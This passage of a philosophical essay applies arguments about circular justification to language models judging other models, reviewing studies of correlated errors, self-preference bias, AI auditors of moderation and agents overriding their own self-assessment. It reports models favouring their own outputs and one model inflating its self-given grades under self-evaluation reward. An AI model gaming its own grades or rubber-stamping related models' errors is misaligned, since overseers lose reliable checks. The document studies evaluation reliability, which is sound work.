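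A process also doesn't always need to be capable of a negative verdict. Vogel pointed out that whatever process leads a person to believe she is conscious could not have led her to believe she isn't, yet she surely knows that she is. Titelbaum answers that whenever she can investigate whether she is conscious, she has a justification for believing it, so his first condition isn't met. He thereby protects his definition but concedes that the simple principle is wrong.

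Titelbaum mentions another awkward case, from *Star Wars*. Luke Skywalker plans to confront his father, Darth Vader, to find out whether there is still good in him. If there is none, Vader will kill Luke, so Luke can't come away with evidence that there is none. But if he survives, he has learned something. Titelbaum sets the case aside because a dead person keeps none of his justifications. The case also suggests a better principle than the simple one. Luke survives only if there is still good in Vader, whereas the King would have heard tales of seduction either way. A good verdict supports a rule to the extent that a good rule is more likely than a bad one to receive it. By this standard, Argument MP supports modus ponens very weakly, because so many bad rules can pass the same test.

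### If the circular argument adds nothing

Dogramaci concludes that some knowledge of validity doesn't come from inference. He thinks people simply find it obvious that modus ponens is valid, much as they see that something is in front of them. The rule's long record of success could not explain their confidence, since Pólya's conjecture about prime factors also had a long run of favourable cases and first fails at 906,150,257. Wright doubts that there is any such insight. Scientists know that bats track objects by echolocation because they can find out independently where the objects are, but nobody has an independent list of valid rules to check our intuitions against. Wright also reports that when he considers a rule such as reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an assumption that leads to a contradiction, he has no pure impression that it is valid and finds himself giving reasons that use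 the rule. This describes reductio well, but modus ponens is simpler, and it is harder to believe that everyone who finds it obvious has run through an argument for it.

Enoch and Schechter develop their pragmatic proposal in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*. A person is justified in using a basic method if she can succeed with it in a project that reason requires of her, and cannot succeed if the method is ineffective. They adapt the idea from Hans Reichenbach's example of a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels a path with his stick and follows it without knowing where it goes, because he has no other hope of getting out. Modus ponens is similarly indispensable for planning. Someone who has decided to take the other road if the bridge is closed, and learns that it is closed, has to draw the conclusion to carry out her plan. One objection is that the blind man has a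 practical reason to walk but no reason to believe that the path leads to safety. Enoch and Schechter reply that surviving, unlike planning or explaining the world, is not a project that reason requires, and that he could follow the path without believing that it will save him. Even if they are right, they have justified only the use of modus ponens. Justifying the belief that it is valid still requires an insight or an argument, and the argument will probably be circular.

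Wright considers the possibility that nobody *knows* that modus ponens is valid, although nearly everyone knows how to reason with it. He imagines people who learned chess by playing it after a nuclear war had destroyed all the rulebooks. If one of them read a correct statement of how the bishop moves, she would agree at once, because it describes how she plays. Someone who finds modus ponens obvious may likewise be recognising how she reasons, not that reasoning this way preserves truth. On this view, circular arguments might help convince her that it is valid, but they give her no warrant. Wright thinks she may still be entitled to the belief, since she can't avoid it in reflective enquiry and has no reason to doubt it, even though enquiry can't confirm it. He does not conclude that her belief is irrational or that there is no fact about validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy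 objects to his earlier use of entitlement for perception, because it seems to show only that trusting our senses is practically sensible. Similarly, a sceptic could agree that we have to reason as if modus ponens were valid and still deny that we have any reason to think it is.

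## Language models that judge language models

An argument for modus ponens has to support a rule, whereas an AI evaluator usually has the narrower job of checking whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model reasons that every year divisible by four is a leap year, that 2100 is divisible by four, and that 2100 will therefore be a leap year. The answer is wrong because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Whether a second model catches the mistake depends on what the two models have in common.

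Both models will reason from general statements to particular cases, but sharing that rule doesn't prevent the evaluator from catching the mistake. An evaluator that has the correct premise about century years will use the same rule to reject the answer, while one that works from the reasoner's false premise will accept it however carefully it reasons. The two models could also share a tendency to make the same mistake without sharing a false premise. For example, both might state the calendar rule correctly when asked but omit the exception for century years during a long calculation about dates.

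When one language model evaluates another's reasoning, shared valid rules are harmless, and an evaluator with none of the reasoner's rules could not follow its reasoning. A shared false premise makes the check worthless, but only for answers that depend on that premise. A shared disposition to err weakens the check in proportion to how often the evaluator repeats the reasoner's mistake on the same question. A shared habitual fallacy, such as affirming the consequent, is the extreme case because the evaluator would repeat it every time. So a developer cannot tell how good the check is just from knowing that the two models reason by the same rules.

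### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, think the problem is more fundamental than the error rate. They discuss AI agents, programs in which a language model can call on tools and read the results. Some tools look things up in a database, but others pass the question to a second language model. In their main example, an agent uses a "risk expert" tool to assess a task, and the second model rates the risk as high. The software then files this rating with the other tool results, as if someone had measured the risk. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering because the software records an opinion as an observation.

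On their definition, a proposition has warrant if admissible rules of inference connect it to observations. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new "validated" rule, and passing text through a tool does neither. They then make three assumptions about the usual design of agents:

1. The outputs of the agent and of its tools belong to the same type of proposition, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
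2. The system accepts the results of tools as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
3. The system decides whether to assert a proposition, assert it conditionally or refuse to, and propositions from language models can influence this decision.

Their "theorem of inevitable self-licensing" follows in six steps:

1. The agent's language model generates a proposition, p₁.
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second language model, which returns p₂.
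3. The system accepts p₂ as an observation. (From assumption 2)
4. The system uses p₂ in deciding the status of p₁. (From assumption 3)
5. Since p₂ is the same type of proposition as p₁, a proposition of that type determines the status of p₁.
6. So the status of p₁ depends on something that came from the same epistemic process as p₁ itself.

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in any system that meets their assumptions. Two corollaries are that using language models as judges is "structurally unsound" unless the system tracks which propositions are observations, and that a stronger judge would not help, since the fault is in the architecture. A designer can avoid the fault by labelling each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator, and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

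The weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6. In assumption 1, "type" describes how the software treats an output, not the process that produced it. A thermometer reading and a guess about the temperature can both be lines of text in the same file. Assumption 1 covers every tool, so the first five steps would also hold if the tool looked the task up in a database of past accidents. Romanchuk and Bondar regard a database lookup as a genuine observation, so sharing a type can't be what makes the justification circular.

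They could say that p₁ and p₂ come from the same process because language models produced both. But two mathematicians also reach their opinions by the same kind of process, and nobody thinks this makes refereeing circular. It matters much more whether the second model would have replied differently if p₁ had been false, and none of the three assumptions settles that. The argument for p₁ isn't premise-circular, because p₁ is not among its premises. It isn't rule-circular either, since p₁ need not be about a rule. It most resembles the bootstrapping of Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against its own readings, but the resemblance is close only when the second model repeats whatever the first one says.

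Romanchuk and Bondar's standard also needs defending. They define a validated rule as one whose correctness is "externally established", and give mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and the axioms of a field as examples. But mathematical derivations rely on basic rules such as modus ponens. If a rule counts as validated only when someone has justified it from outside, no basic rule is validated and no proposition that depends on one has any warrant. If people may start from some rules without an outside justification, as Boghossian thinks, then a language model that applies those rules correctly to observations has built the kind of chain that the definition requires.

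The requirement that each step add an observation or a rule also has an odd consequence. A long proof from familiar axioms by familiar rules seems to add neither. If so, the requirement implies that the proof gives no new warrant for the theorem. Dummett called a similar view of deduction nonsense.

Romanchuk and Bondar are right that software should not record a model's opinion as a measurement, and their proposed labels would help anyone trying to trace a decision to its sources. But their sample code "always" counts a generator's output as weak, regardless of which model produced it or how often such models are right. This discards useful information, because the verdict of a judge with a known record is evidence even if it isn't an observation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that AI judges often agreed moderately or strongly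 with human experts where researchers had compared the two, though agreement varied a great deal from task to task.

### How much an acceptance tells you

An evaluator's true positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Together they determine how much an acceptance should raise your confidence:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

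Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose the reasoner gets 60 out of 100 questions right, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 54 of them. What an acceptance is worth then depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers it lets through:

| False positive rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
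|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| 80% | 54 | 32 | 63% |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60% |

In the first row, the formula multiplies the odds by 4.5, so the check is well worth having. In the last row, it multiplies them by 1, so accepted answers are no more likely to be correct than the reasoner's answers in general. If the false positive rate were even higher, acceptance would be a reason to trust an answer less.

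The formula includes neither the evaluator's rules nor its resemblance to the reasoner. Any resemblance matters through its effect on the two rates, mainly by raising the false positive rate. The corollary about stronger models is therefore false as a claim about evidence. If a developer replaces an evaluator that passes 80% of wrong answers with one that passes 20%, she learns far more from each acceptance, although both evaluators are language models used in the same role.

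The formula needs a false positive rate, which can be measured only if someone knows which answers are wrong. This is easy in arithmetic but hard for philosophical arguments. A developer who used the evaluator's own verdicts as the answer key would get a false positive rate of zero, however inaccurate the evaluator was.

The rates are also averages over different kinds of mistake. Suppose the evaluator in the first row catches all 32 of the reasoner's careless slips, and the eight wrong answers it accepts all rest on the false premise about leap years. It would then be useless for questions about 2100, and running it again would remove none of the eight mistakes.

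### Checking oneself, a relative and a stranger

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured these rates for 37 open models from seven families, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks with checkable answers, ranging from Sudoku and competition mathematics to social science and everyday common sense. One model, the reasoner, proposed an answer to each problem. An evaluator then received the problem and the proposed answer, with instructions to act as a teacher, reason step by step and judge the answer correct or incorrect. The evaluator could be the reasoner itself, a different model from the same family or a model from another family.

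Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the reasoner's answers that are right. In the table above, it is 27 percentage points in the first row, 3 in the second and 0 in the third. It indicates how much accuracy would improve if a developer made the reasoner try again until the evaluator accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts, and the observed gains closely followed the calculated ones. An evaluator's accuracy is a poorer guide to this improvement, because an evaluator that accepts everything has zero gain but is 95% accurate if the reasoner is right 95% of the time.

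Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their own family, and most from checking those of other families. This pattern was clearest in the strongest families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate evaluators overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Training models to reason had a similar effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy at solving problems by 35.4% and made them much better at checking other families' answers, but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

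Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance was responsible by comparing the text of the models' solutions. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the evaluator accepted. Among pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find, because the evaluator only has to look for repeated digits. But the evaluator needs much the same knowledge as the reasoner to check a claim about chemistry, so a gap in that knowledge will affect both.

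Lu and colleagues propose an alternative explanation for the self-checking results. Strong models may already check their work while solving a problem, leaving little for a second check to find. The team searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from checking themselves.

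If this is right, self-checking has some value, and much of its benefit is already in the first answer, though a phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that the check worked. But earlier checking can't explain why, when several evaluators judge the same reasoner, the ones most like it do worst, because the reasoner's checking is the same for all of them. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with similarity adjusted for each reasoner's average, the more similar evaluators across families still accepted more errors and brought smaller gains. Both explanations are probably partly true. The mistakes that survive a model's own checking are the ones it is worst at noticing, and a similar model will often be bad at noticing them too.

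### When two models are wrong together

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. In results from the Helm leaderboard, covering 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the models agreed 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a second set of results, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

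Chance is a low baseline for agreement, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. Even two students who had never met would agree more often than chance predicts. But tempting options don't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other features, agreement in the larger set was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models that shared a basic architecture. On Helm, the effect of a shared company was 2.2 points.

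More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them on different architectures. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than she expects. One reason for the agreement may be that good models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of the ones they miss have a tempting wrong answer.

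Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge gave credit whenever another model had picked the same wrong option, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge. The inflation was often greater for models from the judge's own provider. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks on questions that they got right and the judge got wrong.

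Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its judge answers 80% correctly. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If the two pick the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the judge gives the model 55% plus 5%, or 60%, which happens to be its true score. If they agree on 60% of those questions, the score rises to 64%. It could be higher for closely related models. On Helm, two Llama models, one built from the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. At that rate, the score would be almost 70%.

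The false positive rate rises with agreement. The model is wrong on 40% of the questions, and the judge accepts an eighth of those wrong answers with chance agreement, a little under a quarter with 60% agreement, and over a third with 97%. It accepts about 92% of the right answers in every case. Even the most closely related judge would therefore be a useful evaluator here, though much less useful than its accuracy would lead one to expect. It is useful because it is right on many questions that the model gets wrong. A judge that gave the same answer as the model to every question would accept all of the model's answers.

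### What studies of newer models add

Several studies from 2026 ask whether adding more evaluators solves the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine language models classify about a thousand items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes with the formula

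effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from judges reporting a contradiction that wasn't there. That is a mistake about a logical relation, and nine models made it together.

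*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and instructions that judged product descriptions, and found that together they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families. Judges from the same family therefore added less, but even those from different families were far from independent.

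Liu gives the shared error a formula. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several models solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. Such a jury fails without any warning when every member gives the same wrong answer. The chance of this is

sᴹ × (chance that all M models are wrong)

where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on a tenth of the questions and s is one half, they will agree on a wrong answer in about 0.6% of cases. If s is 0.9, this rises to 6.6%. In Liu's measurements it never happened on two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, but it happened on 3% of the questions in a test of graduate science and 14% of those in a test of broad knowledge.

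Liu also compared ways of choosing among twelve answers from a single model on one of the competitions. When one model scored the answers, it picked a right one for 30% of the problems. The most common answer was right for 37%, and the answer favoured by a jury of four models was right for 57%. No method of choosing could have beaten the jury, because none of the twelve answers to the remaining problems was right. These figures are rough because there were only 30 problems, but the jury beat the scoring model on all seven benchmarks. In science, its lead over the most common answer was small.

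Using a second model as a reviewer doesn't always catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that, according to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also discarded one run of self-reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.

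*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have particular trouble recognizing their own errors. The team asked six fairly small models questions about medical images and collected the wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how plausible each error is. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept 70–90% of equally plausible errors of its own.

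Jin and colleagues then hid the proposed answer and made the model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases it produced the same error or one compatible with it. A different procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The model first gives a fresh answer, and the system turns the disagreement between the two answers into a small question about the image. If one answer places an abnormality on the left and the other on the right, the question might be which side looks cloudy. The same model answers this question in a new session without seeing either earlier answer, and the system keeps the original answer only if the new observation supports it.

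This result is evidence against the idea that a model's check of itself is worthless just because the same process produced the answer, since the model, its training and its rules stayed the same and only the question changed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and also became better at checking the solutions of others.

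Studies of the newest commercial models mostly measure whether a judge favours its own work, which is a slightly different question. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Opus 5 raised its own answers by almost a full position when ranking, but hardly at all when scoring. *K-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol over-scored its own runs by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. Sol also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while the two other judges ranked it fourth. The study could not determine whether Sol recognised a related model or judged quality differently.

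Comparing the judges with people helps to separate the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) made this comparison and also subtracted the bias of six unrelated judges. Claude Sonnet 4 still preferred answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 percentage points more than it should have, and GPT-5 preferred those from GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points more.

Detailed marking rubrics reduce favouritism in some cases. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, using a fixed rubric, gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers an average of 0.886. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong favouritism even with rubrics. On a measure where 1 means no bias towards related models, GPT-5 scored 11.9 when judging code, while Claude Sonnet scored 1.6 on code and 0.9 on health questions.

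These figures are only indirect evidence of shared errors, because a judge can prefer its own style and still catch every faulty inference. Different language models can also make different mistakes as judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the wrong verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the errors depended heavily on the model, with some models strict where others were lenient.

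Judges can also agree for more than one reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places. Similar training might explain this, but the judges might also have read the instructions literally where the human markers followed unwritten conventions. In that case, the shared "errors" are partly a fault in the instructions.

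### A reply to the charge of circularity

Michael O'Herlihy and Rosa Català, engineers at Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) that an AI that moderates posts should not be assessed by how often it agrees with human moderators, because the rules for posts often allow more than one decision. They had a language model audit more than 193,000 decisions by an AI moderator. For each decision, the auditor had to cite a rule and classify the decision as following from the rules clearly, plausibly or not at all. The AI moderator scored 45.7% on a standard measure of agreement with people, but the auditor rated 92.3% of its decisions as defensible.

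The obvious objection is that one model is approving another's decisions, and perhaps its own. O'Herlihy and Català recognise that an auditor may tend to justify the moderator's decisions if both are built on the same model. In at least one of their analyses, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both moderator and auditor, and they leave a comparison with other auditors to future work. They offer four lines of evidence that their results are not circular.

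They first point to the gap itself. They say that an auditor that merely preferred the moderator's decisions would have found few of them defensible, whereas this one defended about 80% of the cases in which the moderator had left up a post that people removed. This seems backwards. An auditor that favoured the moderator would find more of its decisions defensible, so the high figure is what we would expect if the objection were right.

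For the second, 121 people rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is the only one of the four that uses judgments from outside the model, and it is good evidence that the auditor can tell stronger cases from weaker ones. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the cases. It would be the same if the auditor had been too lenient about all 30 by the same amount, so it can't rule out the leniency that the objection is about.

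The third line of evidence is an experiment in which the auditor judged 37,286 decisions from one community three times, first with only the titles of the rules, then with short descriptions, then with the full text. The share of cases in which it judged that the rules could support the opposite decision fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%, so the auditor was responding to the rules and not just expressing a fixed preference. However, the share of decisions it judged defensible rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%, which is consistent with an auditor that uses the rules but still favors the moderator in doubtful cases.

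The auditor's confidence varied most across repeated audits in the cases it called ambiguous. O'Herlihy and Català describe the ambiguity labels and the variation in confidence as different instruments that support each other. But both come from the same model, and a model can be consistently uncertain about cases it misjudges.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* also reports a more informative test, which included 123 cases with the moderation decision reversed. The system combined the auditor's confidence with a simple check that the cited rule existed, and it flagged 115 of the reversed decisions. An auditor that approved everything would have failed this test, but a reversed decision is probably easier to spot than a mistake the auditor would have made itself. To answer the objection, people would have to identify a sample of the moderator's own indefensible decisions and count how many the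 auditor had passed.

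## When the evaluator rejects what the reasoner concludes

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent can become worse at telling good reasoning from bad if it drops every conclusion it judges unjustified. Dropping such conclusions is the obvious design for an agent that checks its own work.

Agolli's example is an agent looking for security holes in a widely used software library. The agent traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and soundly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. Before the agent files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record reviews the investigation. The evaluator finds no specific mistake, but warns that investigations with these features have usually turned out to be defective. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent can't know that. The part of the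 agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes that the function is unsafe.

The source code is first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, while the warning is higher-order evidence about whether the agent reasoned well in answering it. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that it isn't justified in believing it.

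Many philosophers think akrasia, holding a belief while judging it unsupported, is always irrational, but an agent could resolve it by giving up either the belief or the judgment. Agolli calls the principle that the agent should give up the belief Self-Assessment Authority, and a rule that enforces it the veto. Titelbaum holds that when a warning about the belief is misleading, the agent should give up the judgment instead. Others, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* calls level-splitters, think the belief and the judgment can both be rational, since each fits the evidence that bears on it.

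### Why deferring looks like the best policy

A better defence of the veto, which doesn't depend on settling that dispute, comes from *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* by Lasonen-Aarnio, herself a level-splitter. Her character Lobelia is working through forensic cases in a mountain hut and correctly identifies a culprit. A friend who is a doctor then tells her, wrongly, that she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while it still seems fine to them. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia may still know who did it, but criticises her for keeping the belief, because someone who ignores this warning would also ignore similar warnings that were correct.

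Ignoring only the misleading warnings would be better, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any human could be disposed to do that. Similarly, climbers learn to check their knots every time. Checking only after a mistake would be more efficient, but a climber would have to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed. Lobelia can therefore either keep her beliefs despite every such warning or give them up every time she gets one. If most warnings are correct, giving them up works better.

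This argument works for AI agents only if an agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than by always deferring. Agolli calls this premise No Discrimination. Even an imperfect ability to tell the warnings apart could make it false.

He thinks it can fail because a system may use information that it can't report. Suppose an agent keeps or abandons its conclusions in response to an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound. The agent is "dissociated" if its self-assessment has no access to this signal and no evidence of how well these choices match the soundness of its reasoning. Such an agent could respond to a mistake that its self-assessment had missed.

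Some experiments suggest that parts of this picture are realistic. Agolli cites Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who trained a classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one dataset the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model about its answers scored 0.74. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also use such information. Raising the internal confidence of Gemma 3 27B made it decline fewer questions, and lowering it made the model decline more.

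Other results fit the idea of a dissociated agent less well. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later to choose between giving a user the answer and replying "I don't know". The ratings generally predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. These self-reports seem closely tied to the process that decides whether to give an answer, whereas a dissociated agent's self-assessment would be disconnected from it.

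Models also keep answers for bad reasons. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B could revise its answer to a question, usually after seeing advice. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and only 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer, even though seeing an answer again is no evidence that it is right.

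Agolli admits that nobody has shown any current system to be dissociated. The studies he cites measure whether answers are correct, but a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning.

### A thousand warnings

He uses an invented example to show what would follow if such an agent existed. An evaluator warns the agent about 1,000 of its conclusions. The warning is accurate in the 900 cases where the reasoning was faulty and wrong in the 100 where it was sound. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each ill-founded one. Conclusions it gives up score nothing.

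Without a signal to separate sound cases from faulty ones, an agent scores 0 if it always defers and 100 − 900 = −800 if it never does, so it should defer. Now suppose the agent has a signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 faulty ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50, which is better than always deferring. The signal is worth using only if it is more than nine times as likely in a sound case as in a faulty one, because there are nine faulty cases for every sound one. Here it is 19 times as likely.

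The self-assessment can't use this signal, but Agolli gives it a cue of its own, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the inference:

| Agent's signal | Assessment's cue | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 38 | 1 | agent keeps, assessment approves |
| present | absent | 57 | 44 | agent keeps, assessment rejects |
| absent | present | 2 | 19 | agent gives up, assessment approves |
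| absent | absent | 3 | 836 | agent gives up, assessment rejects |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when its own information makes sound reasoning more likely than not. With the cue, 40 of 60 conclusions are well-founded, so it approves all 60. Without the cue, only 60 of 940 are, so it rejects all 940. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, so it seems qualified to overrule the agent.

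But a veto changes what the agent does only in the second row, where the self-assessment is wrong 57 times out of 101, so the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. Most of the self-assessment's correct verdicts are in the last row, where the agent would have given up the conclusion anyway. An evaluator's overall reliability therefore doesn't show how reliable it is when it disagrees with the reasoner, even if the evaluator is a separate system.

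The result depends on the scoring, as Agolli acknowledges. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief does more harm than a true one does good. If the penalty for each ill-founded conclusion were 1.5 points, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions would lower the total score by 9 points, and the veto would be an improvement. The veto becomes the better policy once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 points. So the example shows that the veto isn't always the best policy, but not that it's usually a bad one.

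The self-assessment's objections are useful even when they shouldn't force the agent to give up any conclusions. Suppose the agent has to decide which of its 140 retained conclusions to report, with the same scoring. For 0.2 points, it can have a conclusion verified and withhold it if the reasoning was faulty. Reporting everything unchecked scores 50, verifying everything scores 67, and verifying only the 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejected scores 73.8.

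### Agreement as a goal and as evidence

A designer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, and let training determine which of them changes. Agolli objects that a conflict doesn't show which side is wrong. He imagines an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the self-assessment is right to reject the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The conflict looks the same as in the software case, but here the agent should abandon its conclusion.

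Real models make mistakes like the auditor's. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model may name Hillary Clinton, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected such errors from three small models. When the models could continue after the wrong answer, they retracted at most about a quarter of the errors. An internal signal of whether the answer was true strongly influenced whether they retracted it, but on these questions the signal was a poor guide to the truth. A signal that influences whether a model keeps an answer may therefore be less reliable than the model's answers to separate questions.

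An agent rewarded for agreement could improve its reasoning, but it could also abandon good conclusions or learn to approve whatever it keeps. Agolli calls the last an echo. He knows of no study that trains for exactly this kind of agreement, but he finds signs that either the reasoner or the evaluator can get worse. He cites Jie Huang and colleagues, who found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

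Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models using the grades they gave themselves as the reward. In a summarising task, one model's grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external reward. This training rewarded high grades rather than agreement, but it shows how easily a self-assessment can lose its value.

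An echo is circular in a harmful way because its approval is guaranteed. In the table, 68% of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps are well-founded, compared with 97% of those that the self-assessment also approves. An echo would approve all 140, so the figure would stay at 68%.

Agreement between the agent and its self-assessment is evidence only if the two could have disagreed for separate reasons. The possibility of disagreement alone is not enough. The self-assessment's cue is present in 20 faulty cases, and the agent's signal is present in only one of them. Suppose the signal were present in all 20 because the same flaws misled both. Each would be as reliable as before, and they would still disagree about 82 of the conclusions that the agent keeps. But only 38 of the 58 conclusions that both accepted (66%) would be well-founded, so the second approval would add no evidence. The two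 may share rules such as modus ponens, provided that each also has some information or method of its own.

### Can the reasoner dismiss every warning?

The most serious objection is that an agent allowed to resist warnings could explain all of them away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then realises that she is at risk of hypoxia. At her altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. If she may go on believing her answer, she can reason that it is correct and so she can't be impaired. After doing this several times, she will seem to have an excellent record. Sophie Horowitz used this kind of case against the view that akrasia can be rational. Aisha's mistake is the same bootstrapping that Roxanne commits with her fuel gauge. Many philosophers avoid this by requiring Aisha to set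 aside the reasoning that the warning calls into question.

Agolli replies that his agent is more discriminating. It gives up 860 of the 1,000 conclusions, including 95% of the ill-founded ones. To show that the agent's signal is reliable, someone has to compare the conclusions it kept with the facts, without relying on the agent's own disputed conclusions.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it requires evidence that the agent may not have. An agent with a worthless signal could resist warnings just as firmly, and it could not discover that the signal was worthless by consulting it again.

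### Comparative Authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a constraint he calls Comparative Authority. If an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason for scrutiny but does not automatically require withdrawal. A designer needs evidence before letting the self-assessment force withdrawal. The evidence must show that this would make the agent better at telling sound from faulty reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that already guides what the agent keeps must also be able to correct the self-assessment, without making it simply repeat the agent's existing judgments.

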